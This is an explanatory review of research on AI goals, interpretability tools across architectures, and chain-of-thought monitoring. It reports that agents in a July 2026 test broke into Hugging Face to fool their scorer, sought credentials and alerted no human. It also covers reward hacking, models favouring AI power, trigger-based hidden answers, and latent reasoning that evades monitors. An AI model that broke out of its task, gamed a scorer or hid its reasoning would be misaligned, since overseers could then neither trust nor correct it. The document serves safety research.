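In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have consistent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders and recorded how often the models chose each outcome.

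They then looked for a single set of utilities that would reproduce the choices. Because the answers varied, they gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². The predicted probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

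The fit improved steadily as the models got larger. Cyclic preferences, like the storage program's for Dublin, Oslo and Madrid, became rare. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1%. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the expected utility of its results. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

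The fitted preferences included some that no developer is likely to have chosen. For example, GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models gave lower utility to outcomes in which an AI gains power by force, but most models, whatever their size, moderately favoured other kinds of power for an AI. Larger models were also more averse to futures in which their own preferences had reversed, as the argument about preserving goals predicts. But the models were only comparing descriptions, and Mazeika and colleagues do not claim that the models would resist retraining.

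### Do the fitted preferences hold up?

The format of the questions can distort the preferences a model appears to have. If a model always answers "A" whatever the outcomes are, averaging its answers over both orders of the options correctly shows no preference. Subtler effects of wording, labels and order are harder to remove, so *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) repeated its analysis with the prompt and the order of the options fixed. It still found inconsistencies.

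The paper used a stricter test than counting cycles. Suppose a model picks X over Y 80% of the time and Y over Z 70% of the time. If its choices came from one ranking with the same kind of random noise on every outcome, it should pick X over Z at least 80% of the time. A rate of 60% would break this rule, even though X still wins and there is no cycle. The paper found significant violations in every model and dataset, and concluded that no single ranking with this kind of noise could explain the choices. Several rankings predicted the choices better than one.

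A single ranking can still predict most individual choices. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven newer models in four subject areas and correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. The two results are compatible because this measure counts only which option wins, while the stricter test also measures by how much. In the example above, a ranking of X, Y, Z predicts every winner correctly but gets the strength of the last preference wrong.

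The same paper reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour. This gap weakens the argument about utility-maximising AI more than imperfect consistency does, because a ranking that does not guide action gives a model no reason to gather resources or avoid shutdown.

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examined judgments that a model makes on behalf of a person whose preferences it has read. If the model values one item at $300 and another at $200, it should answer $100 when asked separately how much money would make up for the difference. The paper found that answers to different question formats did not fit one stable set of dollar values. This is evidence about how models produce numbers on request, and only indirectly about any preferences of their own.

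Mazeika and colleagues found real regularities in models' answers, but regularity alone is not enough to establish its cause. A model that predicted what a thoughtful person would say could also answer consistently, and would become more consistent as its predictions improved.

### A character learned from text

Another account is based on how developers train chat models. A language model first learns to continue text in the voices of many kinds of people and characters, including doctors, swindlers and fictional villains. Later training makes it respond as one character, the helpful assistant. On this account, the goals visible in a conversation belong to that character, much as Macbeth's ambition belongs to Macbeth and not to the actor.

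Early versions of the account emphasised how easily a prompt could change the character, and some held that the underlying network had no goals of its own. Newer versions focus more on how later training selects and alters the character. When developers reward a response, training also favours the kinds of character who would give it. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained chat models to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The models then gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to programming. This did not happen when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. The code was equally insecure in both cases, so the apparent intention behind it seems to have mattered more than the flaws themselves.

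The account fits less well with models that have had extensive reinforcement learning. Some have written pages of repetitive, barely intelligible reasoning while deciding whether to cheat, unlike the reasoning of any ordinary human character. Training on long tasks may also add habits that no writer in the original text had. The account probably fits chat models best, and fits less well with agents whose developers reward them mainly for passing automatic tests.

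The accounts overlap, and more than one may be true of the same system, but they differ about when a system would seek power.

| Account | Source of the behaviour | When to expect power-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Learned optimiser | A search for plans that serve a learned objective | When the objective concerns the long-term future, possibly only after training has ended |
| Strengthened computations | Whatever training strengthened | When gaining access or resources often led to reward, or when power would serve something the agent has learned to value |
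| One utility function | A consistent ranking of outcomes | When the ranking favours power or outcomes that power would help to bring about, and the system acts on it |
| Learned character | A role based on human writing | When the character would seek power in that situation, perhaps from a human-like wish to survive |

Under the last account, an AI with a helpful character could still be unsafe. People generally resist being killed or brainwashed, and a character based on people might object to shutdown or retraining for similar reasons. But the account does not predict that nearly every capable system will seek power.

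### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known security flaw and has to use the flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release.

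The first explanation of the break-in, given in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, was that the agents wanted the answers and broke in to steal them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

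They found that the agents already had a general method for producing the hidden strings, but wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would read the record of their actions and reject a string they had obtained in an unintended way. A mistake in the set-up had also made many of the agents' tasks impossible. The agents therefore looked for information about the scorer so that they could fool it.

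The investigators had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of other attempts. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely, and thought the two main motives were often hard to separate. We can therefore be fairly confident that the scorer was the more common motive, but the exact shares are uncertain.

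The incident may not contradict Turner's view that reward would be at most a secondary concern, even though agents that want to fool a scorer behave much as agents that want reward would. A test score is not a training reward, and an agent may care about passing the check without caring about any later change to its weights. The behaviour also fits his concession about varied training. If developers reward an agent on thousands of automatically scored tasks, working out what the scorer will accept could help on almost all of them.

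However, the agents did not behave like simple maximisers of their own scores. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and many shared discoveries that did not help them. The sacrifice was sometimes small, since several of these agents believed the scorer would reject them anyway, but that does not explain why they helped the others at all.

The incident also gives limited support to the argument about instrumental goals. Of the 100 agents, 66 showed an interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, which would be useful for many purposes. This was resource-gathering in pursuit of a task. But many agents had no clear idea how the break-in would help them and just hoped to find something useful. Some ended their own runs for the sake of an experiment, which is hard to reconcile with a strong drive for self-preservation. The investigation does not show that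 the agents had one lasting goal beyond the test, or that they were running the kind of search Hubinger and colleagues described.

In their reasoning, the agents often sounded like people on a team, writing of "peers" and a "collective". One justified carrying on partly on the grounds that "peers [are] doing it". Many recognised that the break-in was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them, and the investigators found none that tried to alert a human. The character account can explain the loyalty and the excuses, but a helpful and honest assistant would have refused. Its supporters would have to say that training or the situation had brought out a different character. This is possible, but the incident gives little support to an explanation that can so easily be adjusted to fit it afterwards.

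In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra describes the incident as more than halfway from the reward hacks of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She bases this mainly on how many agents were involved, how they cooperated and how ambitious their plans were. She also notes that they were not trying very hard to deceive people. The estimate is a personal judgement and depends on future agents directing the same abilities at a longer-term goal. The incident is strong evidence that agents can organise at scale around an unintended aim, but weaker evidence that they will develop an aim that outlasts the task.

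To choose between the accounts, investigators would need to know how training produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR has called for companies to investigate this after serious incidents. Investigators could also run experiments that separate the possible motives. For example, they could offer an agent a choice between a genuine solution that the scorer will reject and a fake one that the scorer will accept, or give the agent the same task with no scorer.

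### From a wrong objective to an unknown one

When the CoastRunners boat went in circles, OpenAI could find the fault by reading the reward function. The CoinRun reward was correct, so rereading it would not have revealed the problem. Developers of trained systems still have to worry about stating the objective badly, but they also have to find out what the system has learned to pursue. They can't read this in the code, and behaviour in familiar conditions may fit several goals equally well.

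The system may also have no single goal. Inconsistent preferences could make it less likely to follow one plan for months, which would weaken the classic argument for power-seeking. But they also make testing harder, because a model that accepts shutdown under one wording may resist it under another, and a developer cannot assume that its answers reflect stable preferences. If selection for long tasks makes agents more consistent, as Grace's argument suggests, they may become easier to predict but also better able to pursue a harmful goal.

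Further training can change what a system has learned, for better or worse. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its political bias fell even in scenarios outside the training data. Betley and colleagues' training on insecure code instead led to bad behaviour beyond coding, and a later study found a similar spread after models learned to cheat on programming tasks. Developers therefore need to repeat their safety tests after each round of training. *Two notions of a goal* points out that learning and acting are separate only in agents that stop learning before people use them. An agent that keeps learning in use could acquire a new goal after passing every test.

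## Do interpretability tools built for one architecture work on another?

When a network's behaviour fits several goals equally well, researchers can look for more evidence in its activations. Most of the tools for this come from research on transformers. Whether a tool works on another architecture depends largely on which parts of the network it uses. Several tools need only a residual stream, the running total of the layers' updates, which recurrent models such as Mamba also have. Others trace attention, which purely recurrent models lack.

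### What the tools need from a network

A linear probe is a classifier that reads a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a network's activations. The researcher runs the network on labelled statements, records the activation vectors at one layer, and finds a weight for each position in the vector so that the weighted sum is high for true statements and low for false ones. Probing requires only these vectors and labels, so researchers can use it on almost any network. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it.

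A steering vector changes activations instead of reading them. The researcher collects responses that show some behaviour z and responses that do not, then computes

v = E[h | z] − E[h | not z],

where h is the activation vector at a chosen layer and E is the mean. Suppose the vectors have only two numbers. Two flattering answers give (4, 1) and (2, 3), with a mean of (3, 2), and two candid answers give (1, 2) and (1, 0), with a mean of (1, 1). The steering vector is then (2, 1). If a new prompt produces (0, 2), adding the vector gives (2, 3), which should make flattery more likely, and subtracting it gives (−2, 1), which should make flattery less likely. The method works only if the behaviour corresponds to roughly the same direction across many prompts.

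The logit lens shows which token a language model would predict if it stopped early. A model normally converts its final vector into a score for each token, and the lens applies the same conversion to a vector from an earlier layer:

LogitLens(h) = LayerNorm(h) × W,

where LayerNorm rescales the vector and W is the model's own table for turning vectors into token scores. Early layers may encode a prediction in a different form, so the tuned lens first replaces h with Ah + b, a correction learned separately for each layer. Both lenses rely on the residual stream, which makes an early vector a rough draft of the final one.

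A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks a vector into a few features from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each feature stands for something recognisable, such as a place name or an apology. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the features' coefficients. Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The vector (3, 4) can be written as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), for a sum of 7, or as 5 × (0.6, 0.8), for a sum of 5, so the penalty favours the single feature. An SAE learns its dictionary from one network's activations, so researchers have to train a new SAE for each network.

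Circuit analysis traces which components produce an output and in what order. In activation patching, the researcher copies an activation from one run of the network into another and checks whether the answer changes. In attention knockout, the researcher blocks attention from one position in the text to another. These methods depend most on the architecture, because the researcher has to specify the parts to copy or block.

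### Steering and probing Mamba and RWKV

The most direct test of transfer is *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2025), which tried steering, the tuned lens and probes for suppressed knowledge on two recurrent language models, Mamba and RWKV. Its best-controlled comparison is between a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model and BTLM, a 3-billion-parameter transformer. Both models were trained on the same dataset, and the researchers fine-tuned both for chat.

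The researchers tested steering on seven behaviours that matter for safety: coordinating with other AIs, accepting correction, inventing facts, preferring immediate reward, wanting to survive, flattering the user and refusing requests. The models answered questions with two options, one of which displayed the behaviour. The researchers multiplied each steering vector by numbers between −3 and 3 and reported the layer where steering had the most effect.

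Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba, for survival instinct, and by at most 0.2 in BTLM, for inventing facts. A Mamba model that chose the survival answer half the time would choose it at most 65% of the time after steering. Steering also had a somewhat weaker effect in Mamba than in BTLM on many other behaviours, and it hardly changed flattery or refusal in either model.

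The researchers also compared RWKV with Llama 2, both at 7 billion parameters. Steering had a smaller effect on RWKV for behaviors including flattery and refusal, but the effect was steadier than in Llama 2, where it did not always grow with the steering multiplier. The two models were trained on different data, so these differences may not come from the architecture.

Researchers can also steer a recurrent model by changing its fixed-size state, which a transformer does not have. Paulo and colleagues computed a steering vector for the state with the same formula, replacing h with the state. Ordinary steering adds the vector at every token the model generates, but a change to the state persists, so one addition before the response can be enough. When they asked RWKV for a story about dogs and added half the difference between its states for "Use French" and "Write in English", it wrote the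 story in French.

Steering the state and the residual stream together generally had slightly more effect than steering either alone, but less than the sum of the two effects. Paulo and colleagues suggest that changing the residual stream already changes the state, so steering the state as well is partly redundant.

The tuned lens worked on both recurrent designs, Mamba and RWKV. As in transformers, its predictions improved steadily from layer to layer and were better than the logit lens's throughout. The logit lens did much worse in Mamba's early layers than in RWKV's because Mamba uses the same table to turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens. In those layers, the logit lens mostly returns the token the model has just read. A researcher who didn't know about the shared table could mistake that token for an early prediction.

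### Looking for answers a model has learned to hide

Paulo and colleagues also tested whether probes can recover an answer that a model does not give. They fine-tuned versions of Mamba and BTLM to answer questions correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and wrongly when the name Bob appeared. They trained probes on easy questions with Alice, then tested them on hard questions with Bob. This imitates the situation of a developer who can check a model's honesty only on easy questions.

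They measured the probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. If two true statements score 0.9 and 0.6 and two false ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the true statement scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means the probe ranks every true statement above every false one.

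The researchers also built an anomaly detector, which does not look for the correct answer but checks whether the model's internal state is unusual. They combined the probe outputs from all layers into a vector x, worked out the mean μ and covariance Σ of such vectors for easy Alice questions, and scored each new case by its distance from them:

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

With a single probe output, this distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean. If the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.5, an output of 3.5 has a distance of 3. The detector had to tell hard Bob questions from hard Alice questions.

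The table gives the average AUROC for four kinds of probe. The difference-in-means probe uses the same calculation as steering. Two probes use logistic regression to fit their weights to labels, one on single statements and the other on contrast pairs, in which the same question appears with opposite answers. Contrast-consistent search uses contrast pairs without labels.

| Probe | Hidden answers, Mamba | Hidden answers, BTLM | Anomalies, Mamba | Anomalies, BTLM |
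|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

Probes did slightly better on Mamba, and anomaly detection did slightly worse. Most of the gaps are a few hundredths and come from one pair of models, so they do not show that either architecture is easier to read. The AUROC of contrast-consistent search fell to 0.54 on both models when the researchers trained it on Alice and Bob questions together.

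These results are good evidence that the tools work about as well on recurrent models as on the architecture they were built for. They are weaker evidence that a probe would expose a model that had learned to deceive on its own, because the researchers had trained the models to be dishonest in a simple way, with an obvious trigger. The researchers also did not test circuit methods.

### How facts move through Mamba

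*Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) adapts a circuit method to Mamba. Mamba has no attention to switch off, but its calculation can be rewritten as a sum of contributions from earlier positions. Suppose the state is one number that halves at every step before the new input is added. After inputs of 4, 2 and 6, it is 4/4 + 2/2 + 6 = 8. Removing the middle input's contribution leaves 7. Mamba's state is much larger and its rate of decay depends on the input, but a researcher can remove a contribution in the same way.

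The researchers used 672 factual prompts that all their models completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by". They blocked information from flowing from particular words to the last position, nine layers at a time, and measured how the probability of the correct answer changed. Blocking the subject ("Beats Music") in the late-middle layers reduced that probability markedly in Mamba-1, its successor Mamba-2 and GPT-2. Llama 3 and Mistral, two newer families of transformers, showed the same pattern.

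The models differed on the relation ("is owned by"), which GPT-2 depended on in the very early layers and the Mamba models only in the later ones. Unlike the Mamba models, GPT-2 also depended heavily on the first token of the text, whatever it was. A researcher who used the GPT-2 results to decide where to intervene in Mamba would choose the right region for the subject but the wrong one for the relation.

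In Mamba-1 and in Falcon-Mamba, a larger model of the same type, blocking the last token's contribution to its own position in the final layers raised the probability of the correct answer to nearly 1, even where it had been low. This result remains unexplained, and Endy and colleagues left it to future work. It may reflect the state that the intervention creates more than how Mamba normally recalls facts.

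As with state steering, the recurrent design made a new tool possible. Some parts of Mamba's state decay quickly and others slowly. Blocking only the slowest-decaying third of these parts, from the subject to the last position, had nearly the same effect as blocking them all, while blocking the fastest third had little effect. Researchers can use this to find the parts that carry information over a distance, but not to learn what that information is.

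Knockout also misses one of the routes information takes through Mamba. Besides the state, each Mamba layer has a convolution, which mixes a token with the few tokens just before it. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Universality* that Mamba often uses this convolution to write information about one token into the state at the next position. Blocking a token's own position may therefore leave some of its information in place. Transformers did not show this shift. The induction circuit they studied was otherwise similar in the two architectures. This circuit continues a repeated phrase, so after "Harry Potter" has appeared once, a second "Harry" leads to "Potter".

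### Do sparse autoencoders find the same features?

*Towards Universality* also compared the features themselves. The researchers trained SAEs on every layer of two models that had learned from the same text: Pythia-160M, a small transformer, and Mamba-130M. They ran both models on a million tokens and, for each Pythia feature, looked for the Mamba feature whose activity correlated best with it. A correlation of 1 means that two features rise and fall together exactly.

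The best matches between SAE features across architectures had an average correlation of 0.74. The average was 0.76 between two Pythia models trained from different random starting points, and 0.81 between two SAEs trained on the same Pythia model. On this measure, changing the architecture made little more difference than retraining the same one. Individual neurons showed almost no similarity, so the result depends on which units are compared.

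The closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single word, a suffix or a punctuation mark. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Wang, Ge and colleagues point out that two complex features can respond to the same theme but most strongly to different examples, so a lower correlation does not always mean a different concept. But a feature for deception or for an intention to resist shutdown would presumably be complex, so an average dominated by suffixes and punctuation is weak evidence about it. The models were also far smaller than the models companies now deploy. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) found that a small subset of SAE features in state-space models held most of the information relevant to a task.

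Diffusion language models need bigger changes to the method, because they take partly masked text as input and revise it over many steps. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had to decide whether to train their SAEs on activations from masked or unmasked positions, and tried both. They also had to apply steering at every step instead of in one pass from left to right. They compared the diffusion models Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B with autoregressive models of similar size, and obtained features that another language model could describe well enough to predict their activity from the description.

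The researchers' steering score adds the gain in the intended concept to 0.3 times the relative gain in fluency. In the deepest layer they tested, the score was 0.38 for Dream and −0.02 for the autoregressive Qwen2.5-7B. In one middle layer, Qwen scored slightly higher, at 0.14 against 0.11. Dream's large advantage in the deepest layer may come partly from repetition, since the researchers steered every position in its text at each of 30 steps.

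A standard way to check an SAE is to replace a network's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how much the network's predictions get worse. If they get only slightly worse, the SAE has probably kept the information the network uses. In Dream's early layers, some SAEs made the predictions better, which is surprising because the reconstruction is missing detail. Until researchers can explain the improvement, a good result on this check is harder to interpret for diffusion models than for autoregressive ones.

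### Hybrids have two memories

A hybrid model stores what it has read both as separate vectors that its attention layers keep for each earlier token and as a compressed state in its recurrent layers. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) tested what each memory does in Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B. They let a model read a passage, deleted one memory and then asked a question.

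With only the attention memory, the models kept 64% to 98% of their accuracy at looking up exact items, such as an entry in a short dictionary, but they scored zero with only the recurrent state. When instructed to answer in a certain language, however, they kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy with only the recurrent state and about 1% with only the attention memory. An assigned persona was also kept mainly in the recurrent state.

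In one case, a model received the instruction "Answer only in French" and then lost its recurrent state. When asked which language it was supposed to use, it correctly named French, but it answered ordinary questions in English. A safety tool that examined only the attention memory would find the instruction but could not show that the model would not follow it.

Deleting a memory puts a model in an abnormal condition, so the researchers also combined the attention memory from one passage with the recurrent state from another. At least 99% of the answers took their facts from the first passage and their language from the second, so the abnormal condition alone is unlikely to have caused the split between facts and language.

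Other work is consistent with this division between attention and recurrence. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) found that in Qwen3.5, attention contributes more to answering retrieval questions, and recurrence contributes more to predicting ordinary text. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) separately steered the attention and Mamba parts of two hybrids, Hymba and Zamba2, on tasks that require knowledge. Steering attention helped, while steering Mamba helped slightly on some tasks and hurt performance on others. Steering a hybrid may therefore fail because the researcher applied a good vector to the wrong part.

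*The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) traced how twelve transformers and hybrids answer a two-step question. If the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, a model asked where the ball is must first find the name Alice and then look up her location. The researchers took the activation at the end of a prompt in which Alice was in the office and inserted it into a prompt in which she was in the garden. The model's output shifts towards "office" if the activation already contains the answer, and towards "garden" if it contains only the name, because the model then looks Alice up in the new prompt.

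In hybrids that alternate recurrent and attention layers, the recurrent layers carried the name forward and an attention layer then converted it into a location. In Nemotron-H, attention accounted for 95% of this conversion, although only 4 of the 28 layers that move information between positions use attention.

After the conversion, a linear probe could still detect the name in all twelve models, but inserting the activation was less effective at making the model look up Alice. In three hybrids with no attention layers after that point, this effect disappeared, so the probe was detecting information that the model could no longer use for its answer. A probe for deception could similarly mislead a developer by detecting a concept that doesn't influence what the model does.

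Kale and colleagues also report a result that seems to conflict with Afendulev and colleagues' zero. In four of seven hybrids, the recurrent layers after the last attention layer could look up a fact in their own memory. Changing the stored location multiplied the odds of the new location by 1.3 to 2.7. Under normal conditions this didn't change the model's first choice, so a test that only counts correct answers could easily miss the effect. The two groups also studied different models, and the effect varied even between closely related ones. It appeared in Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 but not in Nano-12B-v2, the larger model NVIDIA used to make the 9B version. Researchers therefore cannot assume that a circuit they find in one hybrid exists in another with the same design.

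### The shared-representation hypothesis

Similar tools might work on different networks because the networks have learned similar things. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if their architectures differ or one learns from images and another from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Their evidence was that the internal representations of vision and language models became more alike as the models became more capable.

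*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that the usual measures of similarity between networks have two biases. Some scores rise when a network has longer vectors, even if the two networks have nothing in common. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to match well by luck.

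To correct for both, they shuffled the data so that the images no longer belonged to their texts, repeated the whole comparison many times, and found the score s₀ that unrelated data would rarely exceed. The corrected score is

(s − s₀) / (1 − s₀), or 0 if s is below s₀.

If shuffled data can reach a similarity of 0.5, a raw similarity of 0.6 shrinks to 0.2 after correction. In a test on 204 pairs of vision and language models and 1,024 pairs of images and texts, this correction lowered the correlation between a common measure of overall similarity and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45.

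Agreement on nearest neighbours held up much better. This measure counts how many of the ten items closest to each item in one network are also among the ten closest in the other. Its correlation with capability stayed near 0.85. More capable networks were more alike in which items they placed close together, but not in how far apart they placed them, and Gröger and colleagues concluded that only local neighbourhoods converge.

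In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) objected that this comparison changed two things at once. The neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances, while the measures that failed are global and depend on them. They therefore built a global measure that ignores exact distances. It connects all the items by the shortest possible set of links and counts how many links two networks share. After the same correction, agreement on links also tended to rise with capability, but it weakened as they required the distances to match more closely. On this evidence, networks converge on which things are related, both locally and globally, but much less on exact geometry.

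Neither result provides much evidence about new architectures. The language models in Gröger and colleagues' study were all transformers. The comparison of Mamba with Pythia is more relevant, but both models were trained on the same text, so their similarity may come from the data more than from the world the data describes.

A developer could not copy a tool unchanged from one network to another even if the two networks agreed perfectly on distances. Suppose a second network uses the same representations as the two-number network in the steering example, but rotated by 90 degrees, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x). Every item keeps the same neighbours at the same distances. But the flattery vector (2, 1) has become (−1, 2), and adding the old vector would push the second network at right angles to flattery. The developer would first have to translate the vector, in this case by rotating it.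 If the distances do not match, no rotation will be exact.

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) translated between Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 using a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that represents two models with one dictionary of features. They found the shared features closest to a sycophancy vector from Llama 3.1, combined the corresponding directions in Qwen3, and steered Qwen3 with the result. Qwen3 became sycophantic in much the same way as Llama 3.1. Both models are transformers from different companies, so this is evidence of transfer between model families, not between paradigms.

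The same study found features that did not carry over. One in Qwen3 controlled censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one in Llama controlled claims of American superiority. An ordinary crosscoder tends to miss such features, because training rewards a feature more if it helps to reconstruct both models. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved part of the dictionary for features specific to each model. In a simulation with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them in only one model, this recovered more of the unshared concepts than an ordinary crosscoder did but raised more false alarms. On the real models, the ordinary crosscoder found a single, broader version of the Qwen3 feature and did not find the Llama one.

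Two models can therefore be very similar on average and still differ in a few important features. A developer who searches the new model only for features known from the old one will miss those differences. Researchers can estimate how much a tool misses by training a known behaviour into the new model, as Paulo and colleagues did with Alice and Bob, and checking whether the tool detects it. This may underestimate what the tool misses, because a behaviour that researchers add deliberately could be easier to find than one that arises during ordinary training.

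## What happens to oversight when a model does not reason in words?

Some ways of checking a model don't require access to its activations. Many of today's language models write a chain of thought before they answer, and a person or a second AI system can read it for signs of trouble, which researchers call chain-of-thought monitoring. If a coding agent writes "the tests still fail, so I'll edit the test file", a monitor can stop it before it makes the edit. The investigators of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face also depended on written reasoning when they sorted 100 agents by motive.

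Researchers are experimenting with latent reasoning, in which a model does some or all of its intermediate work in vectors instead of text. The main attraction is that it could take less computation, since a written chain of thought can run to thousands of tokens. But if all the work is in vectors, a monitor can read only the answer. The loss of oversight would depend on how much a written chain of thought reveals about the model's reasoning, and on whether other tools can replace it.

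### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

Inside a transformer, information moves up through the layers and from earlier positions to later ones, but never from a later layer back to an earlier one. After the last layer, the model picks a token, which enters the first layer at the next step. If a problem needs more sequential steps than the layers can perform, the model has to write down an intermediate result and continue from there.

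Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned this argument into a measurement. They also explain that people can usually understand what a language model writes because it first learns to predict human text, so the most useful meaning for a token is generally the one people give it. Later training that rewards correct answers can weaken this link to human meaning, although they think it has influenced the chain of thought less so far than the original training.

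The argument covers only long sequences of reasoning. A transformer does a lot of computation in parallel within a single pass, and none of it has to appear in the text. Flattering a user probably takes very few steps, so a model may do it without ever mentioning it. Planning a long deception is harder to hide. Under widely believed conjectures in complexity theory, shallow computations of reasonable size cannot solve some planning problems. Monitoring should therefore work best against misbehaviour that requires many steps of reasoning.

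### Measuring reasoning that bypasses text

Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest sequence of operations a system can perform without passing through something people can read. To calculate it, researchers break the network into elementary operations on at most two numbers, and assume that operations run at the same time if they don't depend on each other. Adding eight numbers takes three rounds, because the first round adds four pairs, the second adds two and the third adds one. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up.

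A tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output has a total depth of 9. The first hidden layer has a depth of 2 because it multiplies the input by its weights and then applies a simple function. The second has a depth of 4 because it multiplies, adds four numbers in two rounds and applies the function. The output layer has a depth of 3 because it only multiplies and adds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used the same method to find that the depth of Google's Gemma 3 1B is at most 4,490 and that of Gemma 3 27B is at most 11,662. The larger model has about 27 times as many parameters, but the upper limit on its depth is only 2.6 times as high.

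Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a rough formula for a standard transformer, using a slightly different version of the measure:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d is the number of values in each vector, S is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 60 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, the depth is 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160.

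Suppose this model reasons for 1,000 steps. If it writes, each pass through its layers produces a token, which becomes input to the next pass. People can read every token, so the count of unreadable operations restarts each time and the depth stays at 5,160. A latent reasoner instead feeds its final vector back into the first layer. Each step adds 5,160 operations to the same unreadable sequence, so after 1,000 steps the depth is about 5.16 million.

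| Design | What enters the first layer at each new step | Approximate depth over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with written reasoning | A token | 5,160 |
| Diffusion model that passes on only text, such as LLaDA | Partly masked text | 5,160 |
| Looped transformer that runs all its layers four times per token | A token, after three internal repeats | 20,640 |
| Latent reasoner | A vector | 5.16 million |

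Recurrence lengthens the unreadable sequence much less when the last layer does not feed the first. In an ordinary recurrent network, the sequence can go up a layer or across to the next token, but not back down. With 60 layers and 1,000 tokens, it has at most 60 + 1,000 = 1,060 stages, compared with 60 × 1,000 = 60,000 for the latent reasoner. Mamba has even less depth because an equivalent calculation can produce its state largely in parallel. Sheffield and colleagues count it as only moderately deeper than a transformer.

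The result also depends on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma passes both text and vectors from one step to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculated that DiffusionGemma's depth is 28.6 times that of the matching Gemma 4 model if people cannot interpret those vectors, but only 1.1 times if they can.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues left it to experts to judge which steps count as readable, while Sheffield and colleagues propose a rule. A step counts as readable if the model originally learned to produce human-understandable output there, and if developers have neither added outputs that humans can't understand nor changed the model to treat the tokens as another kind of data. DiffusionGemma's vectors fail this test. A company can apply the rule before it trains a model, but a chain of thought still counts as readable after further training has turned it into gibberish.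 A low depth therefore limits hidden reasoning only as long as the text stays legible.

### How Coconut and CODI replace words with vectors

Most of the 2026 experiments use one or both of two latent reasoners, Coconut and CODI. Each starts from an ordinary language model. After the model has read a question, it computes a final-layer vector h as usual. Instead of converting h into a token, it uses h to form the next input:

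next input = g(h).

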